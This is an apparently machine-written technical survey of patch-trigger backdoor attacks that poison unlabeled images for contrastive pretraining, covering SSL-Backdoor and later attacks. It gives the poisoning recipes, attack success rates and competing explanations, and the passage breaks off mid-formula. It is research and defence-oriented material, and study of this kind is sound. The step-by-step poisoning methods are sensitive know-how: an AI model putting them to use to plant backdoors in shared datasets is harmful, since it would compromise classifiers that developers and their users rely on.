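# Patch-trigger backdoors in contrastive image pretraining: poisoning unlabeled images of a target category

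## Contrastive pretraining and how a backdoor enters it

A patch-trigger backdoor is a hidden fault in an image classifier. The classifier handles ordinary pictures about as well as any other, but when a picture contains a particular small square (the trigger patch), it tends to predict a category the attacker has chosen (the target category), whatever the picture shows. The attacker also chooses the patch. Attackers can plant the fault before anyone builds the classifier, by slipping doctored pictures into the unlabeled images on which developers pretrain a network. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) described the first attack of this kind, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor.

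Contrastive pretraining trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. For ResNet-50, a common image network, the list has 2,048 entries. The individual entries mean little, but images of similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions, so a very simple classifier can tell the categories apart. Developers used to train encoders on hand-labeled images. Contrastive pretraining needs no labels, so the training set can include as many images as developers can collect from the web. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained one encoder on 940 million public Instagram images, which is too many for anyone to look through.

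### Views and random crops

Contrastive pretraining trains an image encoder without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, called views, and trains the encoder to give similar vectors to views of the same image and dissimilar vectors to views of different images.

The recipe for making views comes largely from SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The program first cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. It then flips half of these crops left to right, distorts the colors at random, and blurs half of the results.

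Of these steps, cropping affects the task most. One crop may show a whole dog and the other only an ear, or the two may show neighboring parts that do not overlap. An encoder that gives such a pair similar vectors has learned that the ear and the rest of the dog go together. Color distortion is added because most crops of one photograph have a similar mix of colors, and an encoder could otherwise match them by color alone without learning anything about dogs.

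Cropping also determines how much of a poisoned image (a training image that the attacker has made or altered) appears in each view. A 50-by-50-pixel patch, the usual size in these experiments, covers about 5% of a 224-by-224 image. The smallest square crop that SimCLR takes from that image is about 63 pixels on a side, so a patch wholly inside it fills more than 60% of the view. Other crops show the patch at the edge of a large scene, and many leave it out.

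### The InfoNCE loss

A loss function turns the matching task into a number for training to reduce. SimCLR and MoCo (short for Momentum Contrast, the method of He and colleagues) both use a loss called InfoNCE. With each similarity written as $s$, the formula that Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) give in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* is:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{e^{s_{+}/\tau} + e^{s_{1}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{K}/\tau}}$$

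- $L$ is the loss, $\log$ the natural logarithm and $e$ its base, about 2.718.
- $s_{+}$ is the similarity between the query, which is the vector of one view, and the positive key, which is the vector of the other view of the same image.
- $s_{1}$ to $s_{K}$ are the similarities between the query and the $K$ negative keys, which are vectors of views of other images.
- Each similarity is the dot product of two vectors. Since the program scales every vector to length 1, it lies between −1 and 1.
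- $\tau$, the temperature, is a small positive constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Strictly, these vectors come from a small extra network on top of the encoder, the projection head, which developers throw away after pretraining.

Suppose the two views of one image have a similarity of 0.8, three negatives have similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 to the query, and the temperature is 0.2, the value that worked best for the second version of MoCo. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 4, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and the exponentials of these are about 54.6, 4.48, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 61.1. The fraction is 54.6/61.1, or 0.894, and the loss is −log 0.894, or 0.11. If the encoder had given the two views a similarity of only 0.2, the numerator would be 2.72, the denominator 9.22 and the loss 1.22. Training changes the encoder's weights to move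 from the second case towards the first.

He et al. interpret the formula as a classification problem in which the encoder must pick the query's true partner from one positive and $K$ negatives. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct choice. Negatives closer to the query carry more weight. In the example, the closest one, at 0.3, accounts for about 69% of the negatives' total, so most of the push away from other images is away from that one.

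The formula does not use category labels. Two photographs of different Rottweilers are negatives for each other, just as photographs of a Rottweiler and a teapot are. ImageNet-100, the usual test bed for these attacks, has 100 categories and about 127,000 training images, so roughly one negative in a hundred belongs to the same category as the query. Encoders still learn to place images of the same category near each other, because those images look alike.

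SimCLR and MoCo differ in where they get their negatives. SimCLR takes them from the batch, the images processed together in one step. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views, and each positive pair has the other $2(N-1)$ views as negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each pair 16,382 negatives. Batches this large work well but need a lot of hardware. MoCo takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from recent batches, adding the newest batch at each step and dropping the oldest, so the number of negatives does not depend on the batch size. Saha and colleagues ran MoCo v2 with batches of 256 images and a queue of 65,536 vectors. With the same batch size, SimCLR would have had 510 negatives.

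The older vectors in the queue come from an earlier state of the encoder. To keep old and new keys comparable, MoCo computes the keys with a second encoder that changes slowly. At each step, this encoder's weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the main encoder's weights. Several of the attack papers also test BYOL, a related method that pulls the two views of an image together without using negatives.

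### The classifier on top

After pretraining, the encoder outputs feature vectors but does not assign categories. A developer who wants a classifier usually freezes the encoder, so its weights no longer change, and trains a single layer on its feature vectors with a modest number of labeled images. This linear classifier has one list of weights for each category. It multiplies the feature vector by each list, entry by entry, adds up the products for each list, and predicts the category with the highest total. Saha and colleagues trained theirs on 1% or 10% of the ImageNet-100 labels, where 1% is about 13 images per category.

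Such a classifier receives only the feature vector. If the encoder maps a patched picture of a panda to a vector like those of Rottweilers, the classifier will label it "Rottweiler", even though all of its own training images were clean and correctly labeled. The developer has made no mistake at this stage and has no obvious way to notice the earlier problem.

### A backdoor without labels

The idea of a backdoored network is older than contrastive pretraining. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defined it as a network that performs well on ordinary inputs, including the user's held-out validation inputs, but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property the attacker chose. The paper's best-known example is a road-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carries a certain sticker. The attacker is a company or person who trains the network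 for the user and can therefore do almost anything to it. Most of the paper's attacks simply add training images with the trigger and a wrong label.

When training uses labels, an attacker can link a patch to a target category by pasting it on pictures of buses, teapots and pandas and labeling them all "Rottweiler", so that only the patch reliably predicts the label. Contrastive pretraining uses no labels. Its loss depends only on which views come from the same image, so the attacker has to control what appears together in an image. SSL-Backdoor pastes the patch on pictures that already show the target category. Later attacks assemble new pictures from a target object, a patch and other material. Researchers disagree about whether the link forms because the patch and object share a view or because one view shows the object and the other shows the patch, and they design their attacks accordingly.

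An attacker who cannot change labels may still need to know them. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who edit both images and labels, those who know the labels but edit only images, and those who have only unlabeled images. SSL-Backdoor is closest to the second case, because the attacker has to find several hundred pictures of Rottweilers before pasting the trigger onto them. The third kind of attacker cannot name a target category in advance, so Wang and colleagues have that attacker aim at general damage instead.

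### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker can add images to the pretraining set. Saha and colleagues suppose that the attacker posts poisoned images on the web and waits for a data-collection program to pick them up. The standard experiment on ImageNet-100 uses about 650 poisoned images, a poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the pretraining set) of 0.5%. The researchers put these images into the benchmark themselves, so they assume that the images would get through scraping and any filtering. The attacker must also be able to show the patch to the finished classifier.

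The attacker cannot control the training. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who does not know the network's architecture, the contrastive method, the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule, and who cannot alter the labels from which the developer later trains the classifier. In a stronger family of attacks, the attacker tampers with the encoder directly, and Chen and colleagues use these attacks as an upper bound on what poisoned images might achieve. The poisoning attack also works only if somebody builds a classifier that has the target category among its possible answers, which the attacker can only guess.

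The attacks differ in how many images they need. SSL-Backdoor needs hundreds of target-category images. CorruptEncoder, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) present in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, needs three, plus a stock of unrelated background pictures. Noisy Alignment, from Chen and Gui's team, needs a set of target-category images and a set of pictures of other things, each containing as many images as the attacker poisons. Models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with captions, are also vulnerable to related attacks, which Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) review in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*.

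### Measuring success

A successful backdoor leaves the classifier's behavior on ordinary images unchanged and makes it assign patched images to the target category. Clean accuracy, the percentage of unpatched test images that the classifier gets right, measures the first effect. To measure the second, Saha and colleagues counted false positives, the number of test images from other categories that the classifier assigns to the target category. Most later papers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of patched test images that the classifier assigns to the target category.

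The ImageNet-100 test set has 50 images for each of 100 categories, so 99 × 50 = 4,950 of them lie outside the target category. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) defines the ASR as false positives × 100 / 4,950. SSL-Backdoor's average of 461 false positives against MoCo v2 is therefore an ASR of 9.3%. The count makes the attack seem stronger than the percentage does, and Zhang and colleagues stressed the conversion when they called the attack weak. A classifier that spread its answers evenly over all 100 categories would score 1%, and clean encoders in the same experiments averaged 23 false positives on patched images, or 0.5%.

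Some papers do not say whether the target category's 50 test images count towards the ASR. On ImageNet-100, including them changes the ASR by at most one percentage point.

A third measure, patched accuracy, is the percentage of patched test images that the classifier labels correctly. It is not simply 100% minus the ASR, because a patch can make the classifier wrong without making it predict "Rottweiler". Even with a clean encoder, pasting the patch on the test images lowered average accuracy from 49.9% to 47.0% in the MoCo v2 experiments of Saha and colleagues, presumably because the patch hides part of the picture. A perfect backdoor would still leave a patched accuracy of 1% on ImageNet-100, because the classifier would label the target category's own images correctly.

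The papers use the same abbreviations for different quantities. Zhang and colleagues use "BA", for backdoored accuracy, to mean a classifier's accuracy on clean test images when its encoder is backdoored. Chen and Gui's team don't define BA, but they report a BA of 12.2% and an ASR of 84.8% for Noisy Alignment against MoCo v2, and state that the attack preserves performance on clean images, so the 12.2% must be accuracy on patched images. "CA" also changes meaning. In Chen and Gui's paper, the later of the two, it varies from attack to attack, so it must describe backdoored encoders.

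| Printed label | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (Noisy Alignment) |
|---|---|---|
| CA | clean accuracy with a clean encoder | clean accuracy with a backdoored encoder |
| BA | clean accuracy with a backdoored encoder | patched accuracy with a backdoored encoder |

A reader who applied the first definition to the second paper would conclude that Noisy Alignment ruins the encoder for all users, but its clean accuracy in that experiment was 68.3%.

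## Pasting a trigger patch on images of the target category

SSL-Backdoor is the first of these attacks and the simplest, because the attacker only pastes the patch on pictures that already show the target category. Saha and colleagues released it in May 2021 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022. It remains the usual baseline; for example, Chen and colleagues compared Noisy Alignment with it in 2025.

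### The recipe

The patches come from an earlier attack on classifiers trained with labels, described in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019). That paper used ten patches, each made by drawing a random 4 by 4 grid of colors and enlarging it with bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between grid points with weighted mixes of the nearest colors. The result is a square of soft colored blotches, unlike anything in most photographs.

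In that earlier attack, the attacker kept the patch secret until test time. The poisoned images looked like ordinary pictures of the target category, but small pixel changes gave them feature vectors close to those of patched pictures of something else. SSL-Backdoor leaves the patch visible in the poisoned images. Saha and colleagues argue that it can still easily go unnoticed, because checking a large unlabeled collection by eye would take about as much work as labeling it.

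One experiment on ImageNet-100 has five steps:

1. Choose a target category, such as Rottweiler, and one of the ten patches.
2. Enlarge the patch to 50 by 50 pixels and paste it at a random position on half of the category's roughly 1,300 training images. This gives the standard poisoning rate of 0.5%.
3. Pretrain an encoder on the whole training set, including the poisoned images.
4. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on clean labeled images, leaving out the originals of the poisoned ones.
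5. Paste the patch at a random position on every test image, and count how many pictures of other things the classifier labels "Rottweiler".

According to Tejankar and colleagues, who reused the published code, the patch is placed at random but with a margin of at least a quarter of the image on every side, so it always lands near the middle.

Each combination of category and training method needs its own pretrained encoder, so Saha and colleagues limited the compute for each run. They used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). A MoCo v2 run took about 12 hours on two consumer graphics cards. Besides MoCo v2 and BYOL, they attacked MSF (mean shift), a variant of BYOL that pulls a view towards both its partner and the partner's ten nearest neighbors among recently processed images.

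### Ten categories on ImageNet-100

In an early version of the paper, Saha and colleagues gave the attacker a much easier task. They patched all 1,300 or so images of the category and trained the linear classifier on every label in ImageNet-100. Over five target categories, MoCo v2 averaged 2,383 false positives, an ASR of 48%. BYOL averaged 3,292, or 67%; the paper prints 2,463, but that average covers only three of the five categories. The highest count came from BYOL with Rottweiler as the target, where the classifier labeled 4,588 of the 4,950 images from other categories as Rottweiler. In all ten runs with these two methods, the classifier wrongly predicted the target more often than any other category, so the patch was shifting predictions toward the target rather than just causing errors.

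An attacker is unlikely to get a patch onto every Rottweiler in a collection, and Saha and colleagues called that setting impractical. For the conference version, they halved the number of poisoned images, a change that had cut the MoCo v2 average to 571 when made alone. They also doubled the number of categories, trained the main classifiers on 1% of the labels, and replaced their first explanation of why the attack works. The table gives the false positives from these later experiments, with ASR in parentheses.

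| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 (9.3%) | 966 (19.5%) | 14 (0.3%) |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 (29.9%) | 1,869 (37.8%) | 35 (0.7%) |
| Ambulance | 103 (2.1%) | 916 (18.5%) | 2,520 (50.9%) |
| Pickup truck | 96 (1.9%) | 378 (7.6%) | 334 (6.7%) |
| Laptop | 525 (10.6%) | 1,823 (36.8%) | 1,321 (26.7%) |
| Goose | 352 (7.1%) | 2,635 (53.2%) | 607 (12.3%) |
| Pirate ship | 466 (9.4%) | 1,045 (21.1%) | 1,435 (29.0%) |
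| Gas mask | 235 (4.7%) | 3,682 (74.4%) | 1,309 (26.4%) |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 (4.9%) | 289 (5.8%) | 624 (12.6%) |
| American lobster | 653 (13.2%) | 820 (16.6%) | 103 (2.1%) |
| **Average** | 461 (9.3%) | 1,442 (29.1%) | 830 (16.8%) |
| **Average, clean encoders** | 23 (0.5%) | 15 (0.3%) | 13 (0.3%) |

In 29 of the 30 combinations, the patch produced more false positives with the backdoored encoder than with a clean one, usually by a factor of ten or more. The exception was MSF with Rottweiler, where the backdoored encoder produced 14 and the clean one 15. Clean accuracy did not fall, so it would not have revealed the backdoor. It went from 49.9% to 50.1% for MoCo v2, from 60.0% to 61.6% for BYOL and from 59.0% to 60.1% for MSF.

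The effect also varies widely by target category. With MoCo v2, the attack on tabby cats produced fifteen times as many false positives as the attack on pickup trucks, redirecting about three pictures in ten rather than one in fifty. Tabby cats account for almost a third of the MoCo v2 total, and the other nine categories average 348 false positives, or 7%.

The table is only weak evidence that some categories are easier targets than others. Ambulance was nearly the worst target for MoCo v2 and by far the best for MSF, while tabby cat was the best for MoCo v2 and nearly the worst for MSF. Each category was also always paired with the same patch, so these experiments cannot show whether a weak attack on pickup trucks is due to the trucks or the patch. Chance probably plays a part as well, since each figure comes from a single pretrained encoder, and later re-runs of the BYOL experiments gave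 very different counts for some categories.

The patch can lower accuracy even when few pictures are misclassified as the target. In the MSF run with Rottweiler, only 14 patched pictures of other things were classified as Rottweilers, yet patched accuracy was 38.8%, against 53.9% with the clean encoder. The classifier therefore got about 750 fewer of the 5,000 patched pictures right, and nearly all of these additional errors went to categories other than Rottweiler. The MSF run with tabby cat shows the same pattern. Saha and colleagues do not say which categories received these pictures. They may have gone to other animals that look like the target, as happened on the full ImageNet.

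### More labels for the classifier

The number of labeled images that the developer uses for the linear classifier also matters. Saha and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 10% of the ImageNet-100 labels, about 127 images per category instead of 13. Clean accuracy rose by roughly 10 points, as one would expect. The attack also got stronger on average:

| Method | Average false positives, 1% of labels | Average false positives, 10% of labels |
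|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 (9.3%) | 606 (12.2%) |
| BYOL | 1,442 (29.1%) | 1,872 (37.8%) |
| MSF | 830 (16.8%) | 1,491 (30.1%) |

With MSF, false positives rose from 607 to 3,379 when the target was goose, and from 14 to 382 when it was Rottweiler, a run that had looked like a complete failure. With BYOL and gas mask, they reached 4,274, and the classifier labeled only 10.9% of patched images correctly. False positives fell in a few runs, such as MoCo v2 with ambulance, where they went from 103 to 72.

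More clean labels therefore do not remove the backdoor. A plausible reason is that a classifier trained on 13 examples learns only a rough boundary for "Rottweiler", so patched images that lie near the Rottweilers can fall on either side of it. With more examples, the classifier locates the category more accurately and includes more of the patched images that the encoder has placed there. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not test it.

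### Methods that do not match views

Saha and colleagues also ran the attack on three methods that do not train an encoder to match two views of one image. Two of these are Jigsaw, which trains the encoder to recover the order of shuffled tiles, and RotNet, which trains it to detect how far an image has been rotated. With 1% of the labels, the poisoned encoders for these two methods averaged 58 and 63 false positives, compared with 47 and 49 for clean encoders, so the attack hardly worked.

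These encoders are weak, however, with classifiers that reached a clean accuracy of only about 20%. An encoder that has learned little about Rottweilers may have few Rottweiler features to associate with the patch. The patch did affect the RotNet results, but it didn't cause more images to be classified as the target. With 10% of the labels, average accuracy on patched images was 34.6% for the clean encoder and 26.6% for the backdoored ones, while false positives stayed near 30 for both.

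The third method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), makes a better comparison because it produces accurate classifiers. MAE hides three quarters of an image and trains a network to fill in the hidden part. False positives rose from 13 to 82, an ASR of 1.7%. But MAE features work badly with a linear classifier trained on so few labels, so Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network on the labeled images instead of freezing it. They name this retraining as one possible cause of the low ASR, since it may have weakened the backdoor.

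### ImageNet-1k and groups of similar categories

The full ImageNet benchmark, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 categories and 1.3 million training images. One category makes up 0.1% of the images, so Saha and colleagues patched every Rottweiler image to reach a 0.1% poisoning rate. They pretrained with MoCo v2 and trained the linear classifier on 1% of the labels.

The patch produced 1,013 false positives with the poisoned encoder, compared with 52 with a clean encoder. The test set has 49,950 images from other categories, so the attack success rate is only 2%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 30.0% to 29.7%.

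That figure understates the patch's effect. The five categories that gained the most wrong predictions were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, Schipperke, Entlebucher and Rottweiler, all dog breeds. If Saha and colleagues list them in order, as they do for a similar result with cats, four other breeds each attracted more patched images than the target, Rottweiler. The encoder seems to have linked the patch to the look of a dark, short-haired dog, which fits several of the classifier's categories. Neither the false-positive count nor the ASR counts a patched teapot classified as a Doberman, even though the attack has clearly brought the prediction close to the target. Both measures will therefore make this kind of attack look weaker on a benchmark with many near-duplicate categories than on one with few.

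An attacker can also cause this spillover deliberately. In a second run, Saha and colleagues targeted cats in general. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to select ten kinds of cat, from Persian and Siamese to lynx and jaguar. They patched a tenth of the images in each category, again a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Of the ten categories with the most false positives, five were cats. The top three were Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561).

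Saha and colleagues do not give counts for these categories with a clean encoder, but they can be roughly estimated. The clean encoder from the Rottweiler experiment had a patched accuracy of 25%, which means about 37,500 errors, or 37 per category on average. Egyptian cat received about forty times that. The result is interesting mainly because 90% of the images in every cat category carried no patch. However, half of the top ten categories were not cats, so the attack strongly favored cats but was imprecise. Saha and colleagues also did only one run of each kind on ImageNet-1k, with one patch for Rottweiler, and the uneven results on ImageNet-100 are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

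### A vision transformer

Saha and colleagues tested contrastive pretraining only on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, so it was unclear whether larger and newer encoders would be harder to attack. Tejankar and colleagues repeated the experiment with ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small tiles and computes how they relate to one another. They pretrained it with MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo adapted to vision transformers, and kept the same ten category-patch pairs, 0.5% poisoning rate and 1% of labels.

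The newer encoder was easier to attack. The patch produced 1,709 false positives on average, an ASR of 34.5%, compared with 27 for a clean encoder. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 70.5%, while accuracy on patched images dropped from 64.6% to 46.9%. The attack worked on every category, with false positives ranging from 749 for ambulance (15.1%) to 2,582 for American lobster (52.2%), a narrower spread than before. The attack was weakest on ambulance and pickup truck, as it had been for MoCo v2, which suggests that something about those two pairs makes them harder for this family of methods.

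Both the network and the training method had changed, so the experiment does not show which change made the difference. Together with the earlier results, it does suggest that ASR rises with clean accuracy among the methods that match views. MoCo v2 had the lowest clean accuracy and the lowest ASR of these methods, BYOL and MSF came next on both measures, and MoCo-v3 had the highest of each. Better features may strengthen the link between patch and category. Four methods are too few to confirm the pattern, but nothing here suggests that progress in pretraining will remove the problem by itself.

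Within a single training run, the attack's strength follows clean accuracy less closely. Tejankar and colleagues tested BYOL encoders saved every 20 epochs. With Rottweiler as the target, the backdoor was almost absent at epoch 20, with 73 false positives, but there were 3,145 at epoch 60. The count then fell to 1,787 at epoch 80, rose to 2,690 at epoch 100 and was 1,927 when training ended at epoch 200. Clean accuracy rose steadily over the same period, from 27% to 66%. The attack became effective well before training ended, and after that its strength depended a good deal on when training stopped. That alone makes small differences between published success rates for this attack hard to interpret.

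### Other datasets

Tejankar and colleagues also tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. They shrank the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, chose airplane as the target and pretrained with BYOL. The classifier labeled 6,187 patched images from other categories "airplane", compared with 741 for a clean encoder. They report an ASR of 61.9%, which divides by all 10,000 test images. Dividing by the 9,000 that do not show airplanes, as in the ImageNet-100 formula, gives 68.7%. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the clean encoder, because with only ten categories, misclassified images will often get the target label by chance.

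In all the experiments so far, the classifier's categories were also categories in the pretraining set. Developers often use an encoder for tasks unrelated to its training images, and it was unclear whether an attacker could attack such a task. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. They picked a dish, pasted the patch on all 700 of its training images and added these to ImageNet-100. After pretraining a ResNet-18 encoder with BYOL, they trained a linear classifier to tell the 101 dishes apart and tested it on patched pictures of food.

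| Target dish | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken curry | 24 | 3,438 | 68.8% |
| Steak | 24 | 2,596 | 51.9% |
| Panna cotta | 23 | 2,158 | 43.2% |
| Deviled eggs | 41 | 4,317 | 86.3% |
| **Average** | 28 | 3,127 | 62.5% |

Here 5,000 test images lie outside the target category. Clean accuracy was 47.6% with the clean encoder and 47.9% with the backdoored ones, but average patched accuracy fell from 39.4% to 12.4%. The attack therefore works even when the developer's own collection lacks the target category, because the attacker's images can supply it. This makes the attack more flexible than it appeared from the ImageNet-100 results. An attacker who guesses that somebody will build a food classifier can prepare by adding 700 pictures of deviled eggs to a general collection.

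The 62.5% is more than double BYOL's original average of 29.1% on ImageNet-100, but either of two differences between the experiments could account for much of the gap, so the comparison does not show that unfamiliar categories are easier targets. First, every added picture of the target dish in the food experiment carried the patch, whereas half of the Rottweiler images had been clean, so the encoder had few or no unpatched pictures of the dish to learn its appearance from. Second, the classifier had 700 labeled images per category instead of 13, and additional labels had generally strengthened the attack on ImageNet-100.

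## Why the encoder ties the patch to the category

Since the loss uses no labels, the encoder must learn to link the patch to the category by matching views. Saha and colleagues think the link forms because both views of a poisoned image show the patch, which would lead an attacker to paste patches on photographs of the target. Zhang and colleagues think it forms when one view shows the object and the other shows the patch, which would lead an attacker to build images that keep the two apart.

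### The patch as context for the category

The argument of Saha and colleagues has four steps:

1. Training rewards the encoder for giving similar vectors to two views of the same image.
2. A Rottweiler looks different from crop to crop, but the patch is a rigid square that hardly changes. Detecting the patch is therefore an easy way to match two views of a poisoned image.
3. In the training set the patch appears only on Rottweilers, so the encoder learns it as context for Rottweilers, much as it might learn open water as context for pirate ships.
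4. At test time the patch looks the same as before. The encoder detects it, and the picture scores high as "Rottweiler" even if the rest of it shows a panda.

Step 2 is not fully secure, because detecting the patch separates a poisoned image from clean ones but not from other poisoned images, which also serve as negatives. At the standard poisoning rate, about 330 of the 65,536 vectors in MoCo v2's queue come from poisoned images, and most of those views show the patch. The encoder therefore still has to use the dog to identify the other view of the same image.

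Measurements of the loss also suggest that the patch does not make matching trivial, though it may still help. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images during training. When training used labels, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster, in some attacks almost to zero within a few epochs. In contrastive pretraining, it fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean images. Most of these experiments used a trigger that alters the image's frequencies (its fine repeating patterns of color) instead of a patch, but a 5-by-5-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. If the patch had made matching trivial, the loss on poisoned images should have dropped early.

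Step 4 also does not follow from step 3 alone. An encoder could record the patch and the Rottweiler in separate entries of the feature vector. The linear classifier trains only on clean images, so it would not learn to connect the patch entries with "Rottweiler". For the attack to work, the patch must activate some of the same features that Rottweilers do. Their appearing together in training images does not by itself explain why the encoder would give them shared features.

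### The object in one view and the patch in the other

Zhang and colleagues explain the link through random cropping. One crop of a poisoned image may contain only the dog and the other only the patch. The loss still pushes the encoder to produce similar vectors for both crops, even though they may have little else in common, so the encoder learns to give the patch a vector like the dog's. A classifier that uses these vectors to recognize dogs will then label the patch as a dog too.

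On this account, SSL-Backdoor is weak because both views of a poisoned image come from a photograph of the target category. If the category is dogs, the encoder can match the two views using the dog alone, without having to relate the patch to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on their own attack, CorruptEncoder, which places a cut-out target object and the patch side by side on an unrelated background. They changed the cropping so that the second view had to come from a slightly enlarged version of the first view's region. Crops this close together seldom put the object in one view and the patch in the other. With the region enlarged by a fraction of 0.2, the ASR fell from 89.9% to 0.9%. Allowing the crops to lie farther apart raised it to 17.1% at 0.3 and 84.1% at 0.5.

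The restricted cropping also lowered the encoder's clean accuracy, from 61.2% to 56.3% at the 0.2 setting. This drop probably doesn't explain the result, because when Zhang and colleagues kept ordinary cropping but removed the other image alterations, clean accuracy fell much further, to 44.7%, and the attack still reached 69.3%.

This is good evidence that CorruptEncoder depends on separated views. It also shows that having the object and the patch in the same picture is not enough, because large neighboring crops would often have shown both in each view. But CorruptEncoder uses only three target objects, on many backgrounds, and the patch may be a poor cue to a category that appears in so few forms. Testing restricted cropping on SSL-Backdoor, where every poisoned image is a photograph of the target, would better separate the two explanations.

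### Showing the patch in only one view

Saha and colleagues considered a version of the cross-view explanation and rejected it based on a controlled experiment. For each poisoned image, they gave the patched picture to one randomly chosen branch of MoCo v2 and the clean original to the other, so the patch could never appear in both views. If SSL-Backdoor worked by pairing a view that has the patch with one that doesn't, this setup should have favored the attack.

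It nearly removed the attack. The encoder might have failed to learn what the patch looked like, so Saha and colleagues added patched images from random categories, with the patch available to both views. This did not restore the attack.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy on patched images | False positives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.0% | 23 | 0.5% |
| Patch available to both views of target images | 42.5% | 461 | 9.3% |
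| Patch in one view only | 47.2% | 52 | 1.1% |
| Patch in one view only, plus patched images from random categories | 47.5% | 47 | 0.9% |

The last row is harder to interpret than the others. The encoder learned the patch's appearance from the added images, but those images also showed the patch on every kind of object, and about half of the patched images no longer contained the target. Under the shared-context explanation, we would expect a weak attack here too.

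A rough calculation strengthens the evidence in the third row, which is the most important. With a 50-pixel patch in the center of a 224-pixel image and square crops in SimCLR's range of sizes, about 78% of crops contain the whole patch. In the ordinary attack, both views would contain it in about 61% of pairs and exactly one view in 34%. In the control, exactly one view contains it in 78% of pairs. The control therefore has more than twice as many one-sided pairs and no shared ones. Its false positives are almost nine tenths lower, so one-sided pairs cannot be the main reason that SSL-Backdoor works.

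Zhang and colleagues, however, need one-sided pairs in which the view with the patch leaves out the object entirely, and their calculation of crop probabilities counts only those pairs. In the control, the patched view is a crop from a photograph of a Rottweiler with the patch near the middle, so it will usually show much of the dog too. The encoder can then match the two views by the dog and ignore the patch.

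The control may teach the encoder to ignore the patch. Contrastive pretraining makes an encoder disregard whatever differs between two views, which is why developers distort the colors of each view separately. Pasting a patch on only one view works like another distortion. The experiment is strong evidence against one explanation of SSL-Backdoor, but it hardly tests whether the encoder can link the patch to the category when the patched view contains no dog.

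### Missing, useful and leaked information

Chen and colleagues offer a way to sort these pairs in an appendix to their paper on Noisy Alignment, which joins a target image to a patched picture of something else. Their argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one view reveals about the other. Lowering the InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on this quantity, so the encoder looks for whatever the two views share. They distinguish three cases:

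- **Missing information:** neither view contains any of the patch or the target image. The pair teaches the encoder nothing about the link and wastes part of the poisoned image.
- **The useful split**, which they call the "sweet spot": one view contains the whole patch and none of the target image, while the other lies entirely inside the target image. The views share no more than the patch and the target have in common, so the encoder can match them only by relating the two.
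- **Leaked information:** both views contain some of the patch and some of the target image. They share additional details, and the encoder may match them by those details instead of learning the link.

Chen and colleagues state the corresponding inequalities but do not measure the mutual information. In one of their defence experiments, requiring every crop to cover at least 80% of the image reduced the ASR of Noisy Alignment from 82.3% to 0.5%. Crops that large nearly always include parts of both halves, which turns useful splits into leaks. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, so damage to the encoder may explain some of the drop in ASR.

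The one-view control does not fit any of the three cases exactly. One view has the dog and the other has the dog with the patch, but Chen and colleagues define a leak as having some of the patch in both views. The reasoning about leaks still applies, because the dog gives the encoder an easier way to match the views.

SSL-Backdoor is harder to explain with their scheme. Most of its pairs are leaks, yet the control shows that the attack depends on having the patch in both views. Leaked pairs must therefore be able to create some link between the patch and the category.

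A formula from an earlier paper by Li's group suggests how. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, introduced CTRL, an attack that adds an almost invisible frequency pattern to target images. They assume that the vector of a poisoned image is a mixture of an object part and a trigger part. The similarity of two poisoned views is then:

$$(1-\alpha)^2\, f(x)\cdot f(x^{+}) \;+\; \alpha^2\, f(r)\cdot f(r^{+}) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^{+}) + f(r)\cdot f(x^{+})\big]$$

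- $f(x)$ and $f(x^{+})$ are the vectors of the object in the two views.
- $f(r)$ and $f(r^{+})$ are the vectors of the trigger in the two views.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger in the mixture.

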